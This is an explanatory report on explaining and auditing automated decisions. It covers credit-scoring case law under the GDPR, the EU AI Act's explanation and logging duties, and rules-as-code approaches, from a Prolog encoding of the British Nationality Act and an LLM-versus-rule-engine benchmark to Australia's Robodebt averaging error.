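| Age | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Address | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Years at the address | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 6.0 (pass) | 4.4 (fail) |

The applicant would see a good score and a refusal, as CK did, though nobody has established that this happened in her case. An expert with access to the software can expose the false statement by adding one point to each factor in turn. An extra point for the address raises the average by 0.6, while an extra point for any other factor raises it by only 0.2, so the factors did not count equally.

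Suppose the company says instead that one more point for the address would have been enough. This leaves out the formula and the weights, but it is true, because the average would then have been exactly 5. The applicant also learns what to dispute, so the explanation is an honest simplification.

An explanation can be true and still mislead. The company could also correctly say that the applicant would have passed with full marks for both age and years at the address, since the average would then be 5.2. But that explanation omits the address itself, which contributed most to the refusal. To catch this, the expert has to vary the factors that the explanation omits as well as those it mentions. Full marks for either age or years at the address alone would give an average of only 4.8, while one extra point for the address itself would reverse the refusal. A court could reasonably require the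 explanation to include the smallest change that would have led to a different result. It would still need to decide what counts as small, because one extra point for an address might mean moving to another district.

The expert cannot try every combination of hundreds of factors, but can apply the company's simple explanation to many real applicants and count how often it correctly predicts the system's decision. The list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert wanted could be used for this, with an authority or court examining it to protect those people's privacy. The CJEU did not say how many wrong predictions would make an explanation inaccurate.

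All these checks require the applicant's original data, the version of the formula in use at the time, and the score the company sent out. An expert would first rerun the formula on that data. If it gave CK a very good score again, the result sent to the operator must have come from some other calculation. But a rerun may no longer be possible after a long dispute. The CJEU ruled in CK's case more than five years after the Austrian ruling in her favour, and SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased OQ's score. Without the data or the formula, nobody can tell from the record whether an explanation is accurate. The GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, so a court might hold a missing record against the company.

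The Vienna court became suspicious because CK's very good score was inconsistent with the refusal. If D&B had disclosed a poor score and given false reasons for it, CK would have had no obvious cause to doubt the explanation.

### What the applicant has to show first

Later rulings have dealt with the need to prove first that there was an automated decision to explain. In one Austrian case, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. The data protection authority ordered the scoring company to explain its logic. A lower court dismissed the scoring company's appeal, after finding that a poor score could automatically prevent a customer from paying by instalments or invoice. On 11 June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned that judgment because the lower court had not established that anyone had made such a decision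 about him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had already held in December 2025 that the possibility of such a decision was not enough.

In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the Bayreuth Regional Court (LG Bayreuth) in Germany presumed that a company which pays for a score relies heavily on it, unless someone shows otherwise. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof made no such presumption. It required a finding about the man's own case, not just a general statement that paying customers treated the score as decisive. In Austria, an applicant may therefore need evidence from the retailer before the scoring company owes any explanation. The applicant can find the retailer by asking the scoring company who received the data, which Article 15 also allows.

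Applicants who can show they were refused are in a stronger position. In a decision published by the privacy organisation noyb (2025), the Austrian authority ruled for a man who had failed to get an energy contract. The company had not told him about the automated decision or explained its logic, and the authority gave it four weeks to provide an intelligible explanation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

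Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, can apply where the GDPR right does not, when a human plays a real part in the decision and the score carries less weight. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

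This right applies against the deployer (the organisation that uses the system under its own authority), not the company that built it. If an employee of the phone operator had read CK's score and refused her, she might therefore have been able to ask the operator for an explanation. But an operator that only buys scores could argue that D&B is the deployer because it runs the system. CK would then face much the same gap that the CJEU closed in the SCHUFA case. A simple weighted formula may also not count as an AI system.

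It is uncertain whether Article 86 applies yet. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date for high-risk systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the delay concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading its date has not changed. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a deployer can argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody can invoke the right to an explanation before then.

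Two national courts have already asked the CJEU about Article 86. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argued in May that neither case could succeed under that article yet, and that both had problems beyond timing. In one, described in Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), a Bulgarian phone company is suing a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer wants to know how the company's software calculated them. The other, C-245/25, raises a question close to the one the Vienna court asked. EU Law Radar reports that the national court wants to know whether having an expert verify the algorithm's result, using their own professional skill and experience, satisfies the right to an explanation. Such a check could reassure a judge that the result is right without telling the person affected how the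 system reached it.

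## The logging duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs automatically, which may help when someone disputes an old decision, such as CK's credit score. The high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III include credit assessment, recruitment and law enforcement. AI in certain products, such as medical devices and lifts, can also be high-risk. The duties fall on the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys software to rank job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

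### Article 12 clause by clause

The first paragraph of the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The provider must therefore design the system to record events by itself, and the system must still be able to do so years after its sale. Notes that staff write up afterwards are not enough. The paragraph does not specify which events must be recorded.

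The second paragraph requires the system to record events that are relevant for three purposes:

- (a) Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which a substantial modification may occur. A substantial modification is a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.
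- (b) Post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance after its sale to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.
- (c) Monitoring by the deployer, which must follow the instructions for use, inform the provider of risks and serious incidents, and in some cases stop using the system.

All three purposes concern how the system behaves in use. Logs that serve them may also help a rejected applicant or a court reconstruct a single decision, but the paragraph does not list that as a purpose. It requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", so the provider has to judge how much detail is enough, and an authority may later disagree.

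Only the third paragraph specifies what a log must contain, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a watchlist. The log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. At least two people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

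Suppose a camera compares 10,000 faces with a watchlist and reports four matches. The minimum log contains the data that produced those four matches. An auditor can use it to check whether the matches were correct, but not to count how many wanted people the system missed among the other 9,996. Keeping all the faces would allow that count, but it would also mean storing images of thousands of people whom nobody was looking for.

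### Who keeps the logs and for how long

*Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep automatically generated logs, and paragraph 6 of *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless EU or national law provides otherwise. Data protection law, for instance, may require earlier deletion. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU law keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

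Six months is a minimum, and it is short compared with a dispute like CK's, which lasted more than five years. A provider that deletes all its logs after six months may still be in breach if that period is too short for what the system does, but the Act does not specify how long would be enough for recruitment or credit systems.

Secondary guides often get these articles wrong. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance page, applies the biometric minimum to every high-risk system and changes "input data for which the search has led to a match" into input data that led to a search. It also gives the six-month minimum only for deployers. agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 12 logging recordkeeping deployer obligations* places the retention duty in Article 26(5), which is about monitoring, and quotes a phrase about "post-hoc verification of compliance" that Article 12(1) does not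 contain. The misquotation is the more serious mistake because a reader would conclude that the logs must let someone check afterwards whether each decision was lawful, which Article 12 does not require.

### What a log of a job ranking leaves open

Article 12 does not require a record of the rules the system applied or the reasons for a result. It also does not require logs to be tamper-evident (built so that later changes are noticeable). The provider's technical documentation must describe the system's general logic, but that description does not explain how the system treated a particular applicant.

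Suppose a software company puts a ranking system on the market in January 2028, and an employer uses it in February to fill a post. The system scores each application from 0 to 100 and gives the recruiter the best 20. The employer has a policy that parental leave must not lower anyone's score. Applicant 0173 took eleven months of parental leave and does not reach the shortlist. The log might contain these entries:

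```
2028-02-07 08:00:03  ranker version 1.2 started, configuration c-19
2028-02-07 08:00:41  vacancy 88: 240 applications received, 3 unreadable
2028-02-07 08:02:10  applicant 0173: file f-0173, score 64, rank 31
2028-02-07 08:02:15  vacancy 88: shortlist of 20 created, lowest score 71
2028-02-07 08:02:16  alert: share of women on shortlist below set level
2028-02-07 09:31:50  user mlind: alert closed
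2028-02-07 09:32:04  user mlind: shortlist approved unchanged
```

The entries serve the purposes in Article 12 reasonably well. The version number helps to detect a modification, the scores and the alert help the provider to monitor performance, and the employer can see what its recruiter did. An auditor who investigates the rejection of applicant 0173 gets less from them:

| Auditor's question | Answer from the log |
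|---|---|
| Which version ranked the applicant, and when? | Answered: version 1.2 with configuration c-19, on 7 February 2028 |
| Who approved the shortlist? | Answered: someone using the login mlind, 14 seconds after closing the alert |
| What information about the applicant did the system use? | Open, unless somebody kept file f-0173 |
| Why was the score 64? | Open |
| Did the ranking follow the policy on parental leave? | Open |

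The auditor cannot tell from the record whether the system followed the policy on parental leave. To find out, the auditor could run a counterfactual test, replacing the eleven-month gap in the applicant's file with ordinary employment and ranking the applicant again. If the score rises from 64 to 73, the applicant missed the shortlist because of the leave. The log identifies the version and configuration to test, but the auditor also needs the file and a working copy of version 1.2, and Article 12 does not require anyone to keep either.

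Even this log may be more detailed than the Act requires. Article 12 does not mention scores, ranks or individual applicants, so a provider could record only totals for each vacancy and argue that these are enough for monitoring. An authority could answer that nobody can detect discrimination from totals alone.

### What the draft standards add

Technical standards are meant to reduce this uncertainty. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the European Commission's request. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal and a provider follows it, the provider's system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. Two drafts deal with logging. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, which the European draft, prEN 18229-1, ties to the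 Act.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. A system could therefore log that no recruiter opened a file before the deadline. For biometric systems, the draft defines a use as a continuous period of operation, which suggests that the provider can log the start and end of a session instead of every comparison.

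The draft also tells the provider how to choose a level of traceability. The provider identifies situations that could lead to harm, including interference with fundamental rights, and then looks up which extra requirements apply. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A provider that considers a lost job opportunity irreversible would probably have to keep its logs longer than six months, since rejected applicants may take a long time to discover a pattern of discrimination.

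For Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A ranking system that had marked people down for parental leave since the day it was sold would pass both checks. The definition suits product safety, where the usual worry is that a machine has departed from its approved design, but it does not cover a fault in the design itself. Other parts of the Act, such as those on risk management and data quality, are supposed to catch such faults before the sale.

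CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 circulated for comment, is more specific about when a system should create a log entry. It groups the triggers under three headings, and the ranking log has examples of each.

| Source of the trigger | Examples in the draft | Entries in the ranking log |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes | Three unreadable applications; applicant 0173's score |
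| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift (a gradual change in performance) | The alert about the share of women |
| Human oversight | Interventions by a person | Closing the alert; approving the shortlist |

An entry can include a timestamp, its source, a code for the type of event, a severity level and the data itself, such as input features and output values. These fields are optional, and the provider selects them according to risk. It must also consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which to log. VDE, a German engineering association, summarised the required content in *EU AI Act*, a December 2025 note. Much of that content concerns errors, including error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. A ranking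 system that discriminates without malfunctioning would generate few such entries, so detecting the discrimination depends largely on whether the provider also runs a monitor for bias.

The provider's documentation may be more useful to an auditor than the log entries. Under the 2025 draft, it must explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which the system logs. It must also specify the structure of the log data and what happens when, for example, the log's memory is full. If the ranking log has no field for gaps in employment, the auditor can at least ask why the provider left it out. According to the draft's introduction, developers often cannot know what is important to log until a system is running, so the European draft has a section on continually reassessing which events to log.

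A separate clause covers log storage. According to VDE's note, a governance scheme determines who may read, write or delete the logs, and third parties get access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft, and prEN 18229-1 had gone to enquiry on 28 May, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for ISO/IEC 24970, still lists the German version as a project. The catalogue lists European publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that may save time. If the enquiry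 goes well, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

### The Spanish supervisor's guide

Until the standards are ready, providers can use guidance from national authorities. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a guide to record-keeping that was developed from a pilot with companies. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to revise it after the EU amended the Act.

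AESIA recommends that providers start with their risk management plan, decide whether each measure in it needs a record as evidence, and document that decision. The guide then lists the fields that AI records most often contain, including the model's version and configuration, the input data and its source, the outputs, and any alerts. The list also has an open-ended item for anything else the record needs to serve as evidence.

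One of the guide's examples is a system that assesses employees for promotion, a task close to ranking job applicants. AESIA suggests recording each candidate's profile, the scores, the assessors' comments, the final decision and "the justification for such decisions". It also suggests an alert if the system frequently promotes people of one gender or ethnicity.

If the employer in the example had followed this advice, the log would contain the profile of applicant 0173 and a justification from the recruiter. The auditor could then use the profile to answer the third question in the table. The justification might be that 20 others had higher scores, which would be true but would not explain why the score was 64. A fuller explanation, written after the recruiter had seen the ranking, would be a post-hoc explanation of the system's result. AESIA's suggestion is sensible and goes beyond Article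 12, but the resulting log would cover the human part of the decision better than the automated part.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Unlike the right to an explanation in Article 86, the logging duties clearly moved, because Articles 12, 19 and 26 are all in the postponed part of the Act.

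The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), list the late standards among the reasons compliance has been more burdensome than expected. But the new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension if the standards are late again. If the logging standards are published on the catalogue dates, providers of Annex III systems would have about six months before the duties start. The presumption of conformity may come later than publication, because the Commission will review each published standard before citing it, according to its *General FAQ*.

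Many systems will also be exempt from the duties unless their providers redesign them. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the recitals apply this test to each type and model. If the software company had put its ranking system on the market in November 2027 and left the design alone, it might never have had to add logging. This gives providers a reason to launch early and avoid large improvements later.

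### When another company holds the evidence

The organisation that has to answer for a decision often lacks the evidence to explain it. Jankov and Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that a decision may pass through a chain of companies, including the software provider, a cloud service and the developer of the underlying model. Companies that connect such services often log inputs and outputs, but may not log the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or the later processing of the output.

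This can happen in the ranking example if the software company builds its system on a rented LLM and the LLM's owner replaces the model on 10 February. The ranking log shows "version 1.2" both before and after that date. An auditor who reruns the application in March unknowingly gets a score from a different model, and the answer to the first question in the table no longer identifies what ranked the applicant.

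The retention rules do not solve this problem, because each organisation keeps only the logs under its own control. The employer may have only the shortlist and its recruiter's actions, while the software company has the scores. The model's owner has the prompts and model version, but it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the ranking system, so Articles 19 and 26 do not require it to keep them. Deployers may be unprepared to manage even the logs they do hold. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often cannot prove that these cover their high-risk AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

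The Act contains a partial answer. The words "under their control" limit the duties to keep logs, but they do not appear in Article 12, which governs what the system must be able to record. A provider therefore cannot excuse a gap in its system's logging on the grounds that a supplier has the information. If a change of the underlying model could amount to a substantial modification, the system must be able to record events relevant to identifying it. The definition of traceability in prEN 18229-1 supports this reading, because verifying that a system matches the version placed on the market requires knowing which model it was using.

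Under Article 25, a provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, except for some free and open-source components. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must, where relevant, explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Authorities can demand the logs that a provider controls.

This answer is legally convincing, but it depends on contracts that the companies sign long before anyone disputes a decision. A small software company may have little power to make a large model owner announce every update or keep prompts for two years. Rejected applicants are not party to these contracts, and the logging articles do not give them access to the logs. An employer can at least look for gaps before it buys by ranking a few invented applicants and asking the provider for every record of one of them.

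## Running legal rules as code: nationality law and Robodebt

The AI Act requires logs, but they need not show which rules a system applied or why it reached a result. Software that works directly from written legal rules can record both as it runs. Researchers at Imperial College London built an early example in 1983 from the British Nationality Act 1981, which defines who is a British citizen. Such a program gives a reliable account of each decision, but the decision can still be unlawful if the program's rules misstate the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, applied a wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

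### The British Nationality Act as a program

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. In simplified form, the rule for section 1(1), on people born in the United Kingdom, is:

```
X becomes a citizen on date D under section 1(1)
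   if X's place of birth is the UK
   and X's date of birth is D
   and D is 1 January 1983 or later
   and on D, X had a parent who was a citizen or settled in the UK
```

In the paper's example, a user wants to know whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program starts from the conclusion and works backwards. It finds rules that end in citizenship, checks their conditions one by one, and prompts the user for any fact it lacks, such as Peter's date of birth (3 May 1983) or his father's name (William). It then has to determine William's citizenship in the same way. At any prompt, the user can type "why" to see the chain of rules that led to the question. After the result, the user can type "how" to see the rule that produced it and the facts that satisfied each condition. The user can then ask "how" about any of those facts to see how the program established it.

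This display is a decision trace. The program can reach a conclusion only if the conditions it displays are met, so the trace gives the actual reason for the decision. An LLM's explanation is not guaranteed to match how the LLM reached its answer.

The trace accurately records what the program did, but the program can differ from the Act. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without expert legal help, and the team corrected it by trial and error as later sections of the Act changed the meaning of earlier ones. Some differences were deliberate. Sergot and colleagues read the Act as making a newborn found abandoned in the UK a citizen from birth, but because the date of birth may be unknown, their program uses the day the baby was found. The trace would then show a date that the researchers considered an approximation. They compared their rules to the axioms of a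 mathematical theory, because a computer can check what follows from axioms but there is no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves.

Abandoned babies also caused a more serious problem. The Act presumes that such a baby has a parent who was a citizen or settled in the UK, unless someone shows the contrary. Prolog normally treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If both parents are unknown, it cannot prove that either qualifies, so a straightforward encoding treats the presumption as rebutted and denies citizenship to the child the section protects. The team therefore let the presumption fail only if the user identifies both parents and neither qualifies. The answer can still change if someone later finds the parents, and the Act appears to have no provision for that.

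The program leaves vague terms such as "good character" undefined. It can return a conditional answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and leave that judgement to a person. Sergot and colleagues never intended it as a working service. They ran about 150 of roughly 500 rules on a small computer and tested them on a limited number of real and imaginary people.

### Exceptions to exceptions

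Statutes often state a general rule, then an exception, then an exception to the exception. Section 11 of the Act made certain people citizens on the day it came into force, excluded some of them, and then readmitted some of those it had excluded. The general pattern is "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". As a formula, this is:

```
required = (not B) or C
```

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested LLMs on chains like this, partly with a fictional law on spacecraft crews. The law requires applicants to have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), but not if the mission is orbital (C). There are four cases:

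| Aged 60 or over (B) | Orbital mission (C) | Hours and licence required? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

The override matters only to people who have the exemption, which is why the first two rows have the same result. The fictional law then adds a further exemption, D, for anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours, whatever their age or mission. The formula becomes:

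```
required = ((not B) or C) and (not D)
```

Suppose an applicant is 59, with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence. The age exemption does not apply, but the veterans' exemption does, so the applicant needs no licence. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused this applicant on all three runs. Most of the LLMs tested treated the veterans' exemption as if it depended on age.

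### The Aethis benchmark

The study compared eight LLMs from Anthropic and OpenAI with a rule engine from the authors' company, Aethis. The engine uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. Software can give such a solver the rules, an applicant's data and the statement that the applicant is eligible. If these cannot all be true, the applicant is ineligible. If a fact is missing, the record may be consistent with both eligibility and ineligibility, in which case it is not enough to decide the case. A solver can also check the rules for contradictions before anyone applies.

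The 225 scenarios were divided into four sets. Two sets, with 56 and 43 scenarios, covered the real British citizenship requirements for knowledge of life in the UK and of English. The other two covered the fictional spacecraft law (68) and an invented insurance policy for building projects (58), which had exceptions nested five deep. Each LLM received the text of the rules and the applicant's details as labelled fields. It normally answered three times, and the majority answer counted. Not every model ran every set.

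All the models tested on the life-in-the-UK rules were perfect, and the strongest were also perfect on the English requirement. Errors appeared when exceptions were nested more deeply, as the spacecraft results show:

| System | Correct in March 2026 | Correct in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aethis engine | 68 of 68 | 68 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | Not repeated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 of 68 |
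| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 of 68 | Not repeated |

In March, Simpson and colleagues took the seven scenarios that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed and ran each one ten more times. The model gave no correct answers in the 70 trials. An office that took the majority of the model's repeated answers would therefore have kept refusing the same eligible applicants. Replaying the decisions would not have exposed the problem either, because the same wrong result recurred every time.

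Every error in the original March tests was a refusal of someone who was entitled under the rules. The researchers then told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Missed exemptions fell from seven to four, but the model wrongly approved 20 applicants, including one with 499 hours where the law required 500. Its correct answers fell from 61 to 44. This trade-off may not apply to other prompts or models, since the researchers tried only one such prompt in detail and GPT-5.4 made just one error with it.

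Several failures disappeared within weeks, although the researchers used the same model names, prompt and test program. Opus 4.6 got six more spacecraft scenarios right in April, while Sonnet 4.6 got two fewer. GPT-5.4 had missed two of the 58 insurance scenarios in March and missed none in April, even with 16 new ones added. OpenAI had meanwhile withdrawn GPT-5.3, so nobody could repeat its test. Simpson and colleagues conclude that providers changed the models without notice. That is plausible, but their software had also caused false results. It had cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and counted them as wrong, which lowered the model's score on 11 insurance scenarios from seven to three. They also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4 because no saved program reproduced it. Whatever the cause, an office that approved a model on its March score could not have relied on that score in April.

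The engine's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. All three authors work for Aethis, which sells the approach and is piloting the engine in UK immigration cases, where solicitors make the final decisions. The score measures agreement with the team's own encoding of the rules, so if that encoding were wrong, the engine's wrong answer would be marked correct and any LLM that read the law properly would be marked wrong. An immigration solicitor on the team wrote the citizenship scenarios, but a non-lawyer wrote the insurance ones and no insurance specialist checked them.

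The engine's accuracy advantage had also nearly disappeared by April. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made no errors on the full insurance set, so the team wrote 20 harder scenarios. The engine got all 20 right, as did GPT-5.4 when set to reason briefly before answering, while Opus 4.7 got 18. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models that the study did not test. The stronger argument for the engine is that, given the same rules and facts, it will produce the same answer next year, with a trace, however the LLMs change.

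That guarantee covers only the last of three steps. Someone must find all the relevant law and then turn it into rules before the engine can apply them. In the Aethis product, an LLM drafts the rules and cites the clause behind each one, software checks the citations, and the rules must pass test cases written by specialists. An encoding error can survive if no test case exposes it. The 225 scenarios did not measure how often this happens, because no LLM wrote the rules used in them.

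### When the facts arrive as text

The benchmark gave the engine its facts as structured fields, but real applications come as letters, forms and contracts. Simpson and colleagues therefore also used nine tasks, with 949 cases, from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests. An LLM first read each text and filled in the fields, and the engine then applied the rules. This combination got 900 cases right. Claude Opus 4.7 alone got 879, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 871 and GPT-5.4 got 595.

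GPT-5.4 scored low largely because of the prompt's format. On one task, when the prompt included worked examples, it answered "yes" in almost every case and got 83 of 154 right. Without the examples, it got 143 right.

The researchers had chosen three of the nine tasks because they suited the engine, and had tuned its rules with the test cases in view. In one of these, on a type of loan clause, the engine got all 27 cases right while Sonnet got 16. They picked the other six tasks at random, and there the engine's lead was small:

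| System | Correct on the six random tasks (850 cases) |
|---|---|
| Engine with an LLM reading the text | 804 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 796 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 791 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Most of these tasks involved a single judgement, such as whether a clause belonged to a certain category, so the engine had little logic to apply. The engine's trace would still show which fields led to the result, but if the LLM misread the contract, the engine would be applying its rules correctly to a false fact. An auditor therefore needs the contract's original text as well as the fields.

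### Code-as-Auditor

Encoding a long regulation by hand is slow, and Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, gave that work to an LLM too. Their system uses GPT-5 to turn each provision of a regulation into a short piece of code with three parts. The first decides whether the provision applies to a case, the second whether the case complies, and the third records effects on other provisions, such as an exception. Together the pieces form a decision tree that a computer can run. (Other systems let an LLM answer first and check the answer afterwards.)

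Using a second prompt, an LLM scores each draft on five criteria, including logical completeness and valid syntax, and returns comments for the next draft. This normally continues for up to ten rounds. To examine a case, the system splits each condition into questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers each question with true, false or none. "None" means the case description lacks the fact.

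In one Korean case, a public agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and published the details on its website in October 2021. An LLM judged this lawful because the agency had disclosed the arrangement. Code-as-Auditor checked the dates separately and reported a violation, since the law required people to be able to look up the information at any time.

The researchers tested the system on the EU AI Act, the GDPR and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. The Korean cases came from GPT-5 summaries of 406 published decisions by the country's data protection commission. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of real violations that a system finds with the share of its reported violations that are real.

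| Law | Code-as-Auditor | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 90.7 | 87.6 |
| GDPR | 61.2 | 57.8 |
| Korean Act | 55.3 | 43.0 |

On the Korean Act, the system found 80 percent of the violations. Together with the F1 score, this implies that only about 42 percent of the violations it reported were real, so a person would have to review every report. The small model, when asked directly, found slightly more, 87.5 percent, but by the same calculation only about 18 percent of its reports were real.

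All the competing methods in that table also used the small model to judge the cases. When Kim and colleagues compared their system with larger models on two other tasks, its lead was much smaller. It got 92.0 percent right on American telemarketing rules, against 90.7 for GPT-5 alone, and 82.7 percent on tax law, against 81.3 for GPT-5 Mini. These leads are about as large as the variation between runs. The small model alone got only 44.6 and 40.3 percent on the same tasks. The main benefits of the system are that a cheap model can match an expensive one and a reader can see which condition failed.

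Without the rounds of checking, the code did not run at all. But scores fell when the researchers allowed more than ten rounds, by 16.3 points on the Korean Act at 14 rounds, even though the extra rounds gave the system more drafts to choose from. A draft that the checking LLM scored higher was evidently not always a better encoding. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the loop certifies that the procedure is well formed, but not that the code preserves the meaning of the statute.

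When a fact needed to prove a condition is missing, their system finds no violation of that condition, on the principle that whoever alleges a violation must prove it. The system lists the questions answered "none" so that a reviewer can follow them up, but the list does not show whether the file lacked the fact or the model missed it.

### Robodebt

Robodebt took the opposite approach to missing facts. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, Australia's Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments made to welfare recipients since 2010–11. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the software issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

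A benefit payment depended on what the person earned in that fortnight, but a tax return shows only a total for the year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread that total evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits with no earnings. Under simplified benefit rules, a recipient can earn up to 300 dollars a fortnight with no reduction, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

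| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | None, as no benefit paid | $0 |
| Reduction after averaging | None, as no benefit paid | $350 |

The annual income is 26,000 dollars, or an average of 1,000 dollars for each of 26 fortnights. That is 700 dollars above the allowance, so the software calculates that each benefit payment was 350 dollars too high. Over 13 fortnights, the calculated debt is 4,550 dollars. The person reported their income truthfully every fortnight and owes nothing.

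Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, so a test that used only steady earners would have found no fault. But many people on benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to get a wrong result because the tax year and academic year do not coincide.

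An auditor with a full trace of the 4,550-dollar debt could confirm the tax figure, repeat the division and get the same debt. The stated reason for the debt would be the real one, and the debt would conform to the encoded rule. That rule was simple but unlawful. The Royal Commission found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the income provisions of the Social Security Act 1991.

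This was an encoding error, because the law referred to income in a particular fortnight but the software used a yearly average. If the software had kept the law's 26 separate amounts, an SMT solver would have shown that the tax return could not settle the case. A total of 26,000 dollars is compatible with no earnings while on benefits, and so no debt, but also with steady earnings and a debt of 4,550 dollars. The correct verdict was "undecidable from the record", and the department needed evidence of what the person had earned in each fortnight. A lawyer quoted in LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, made the same point, saying that an annual figure cannot satisfy anyone of what a person earned in a given past fortnight.

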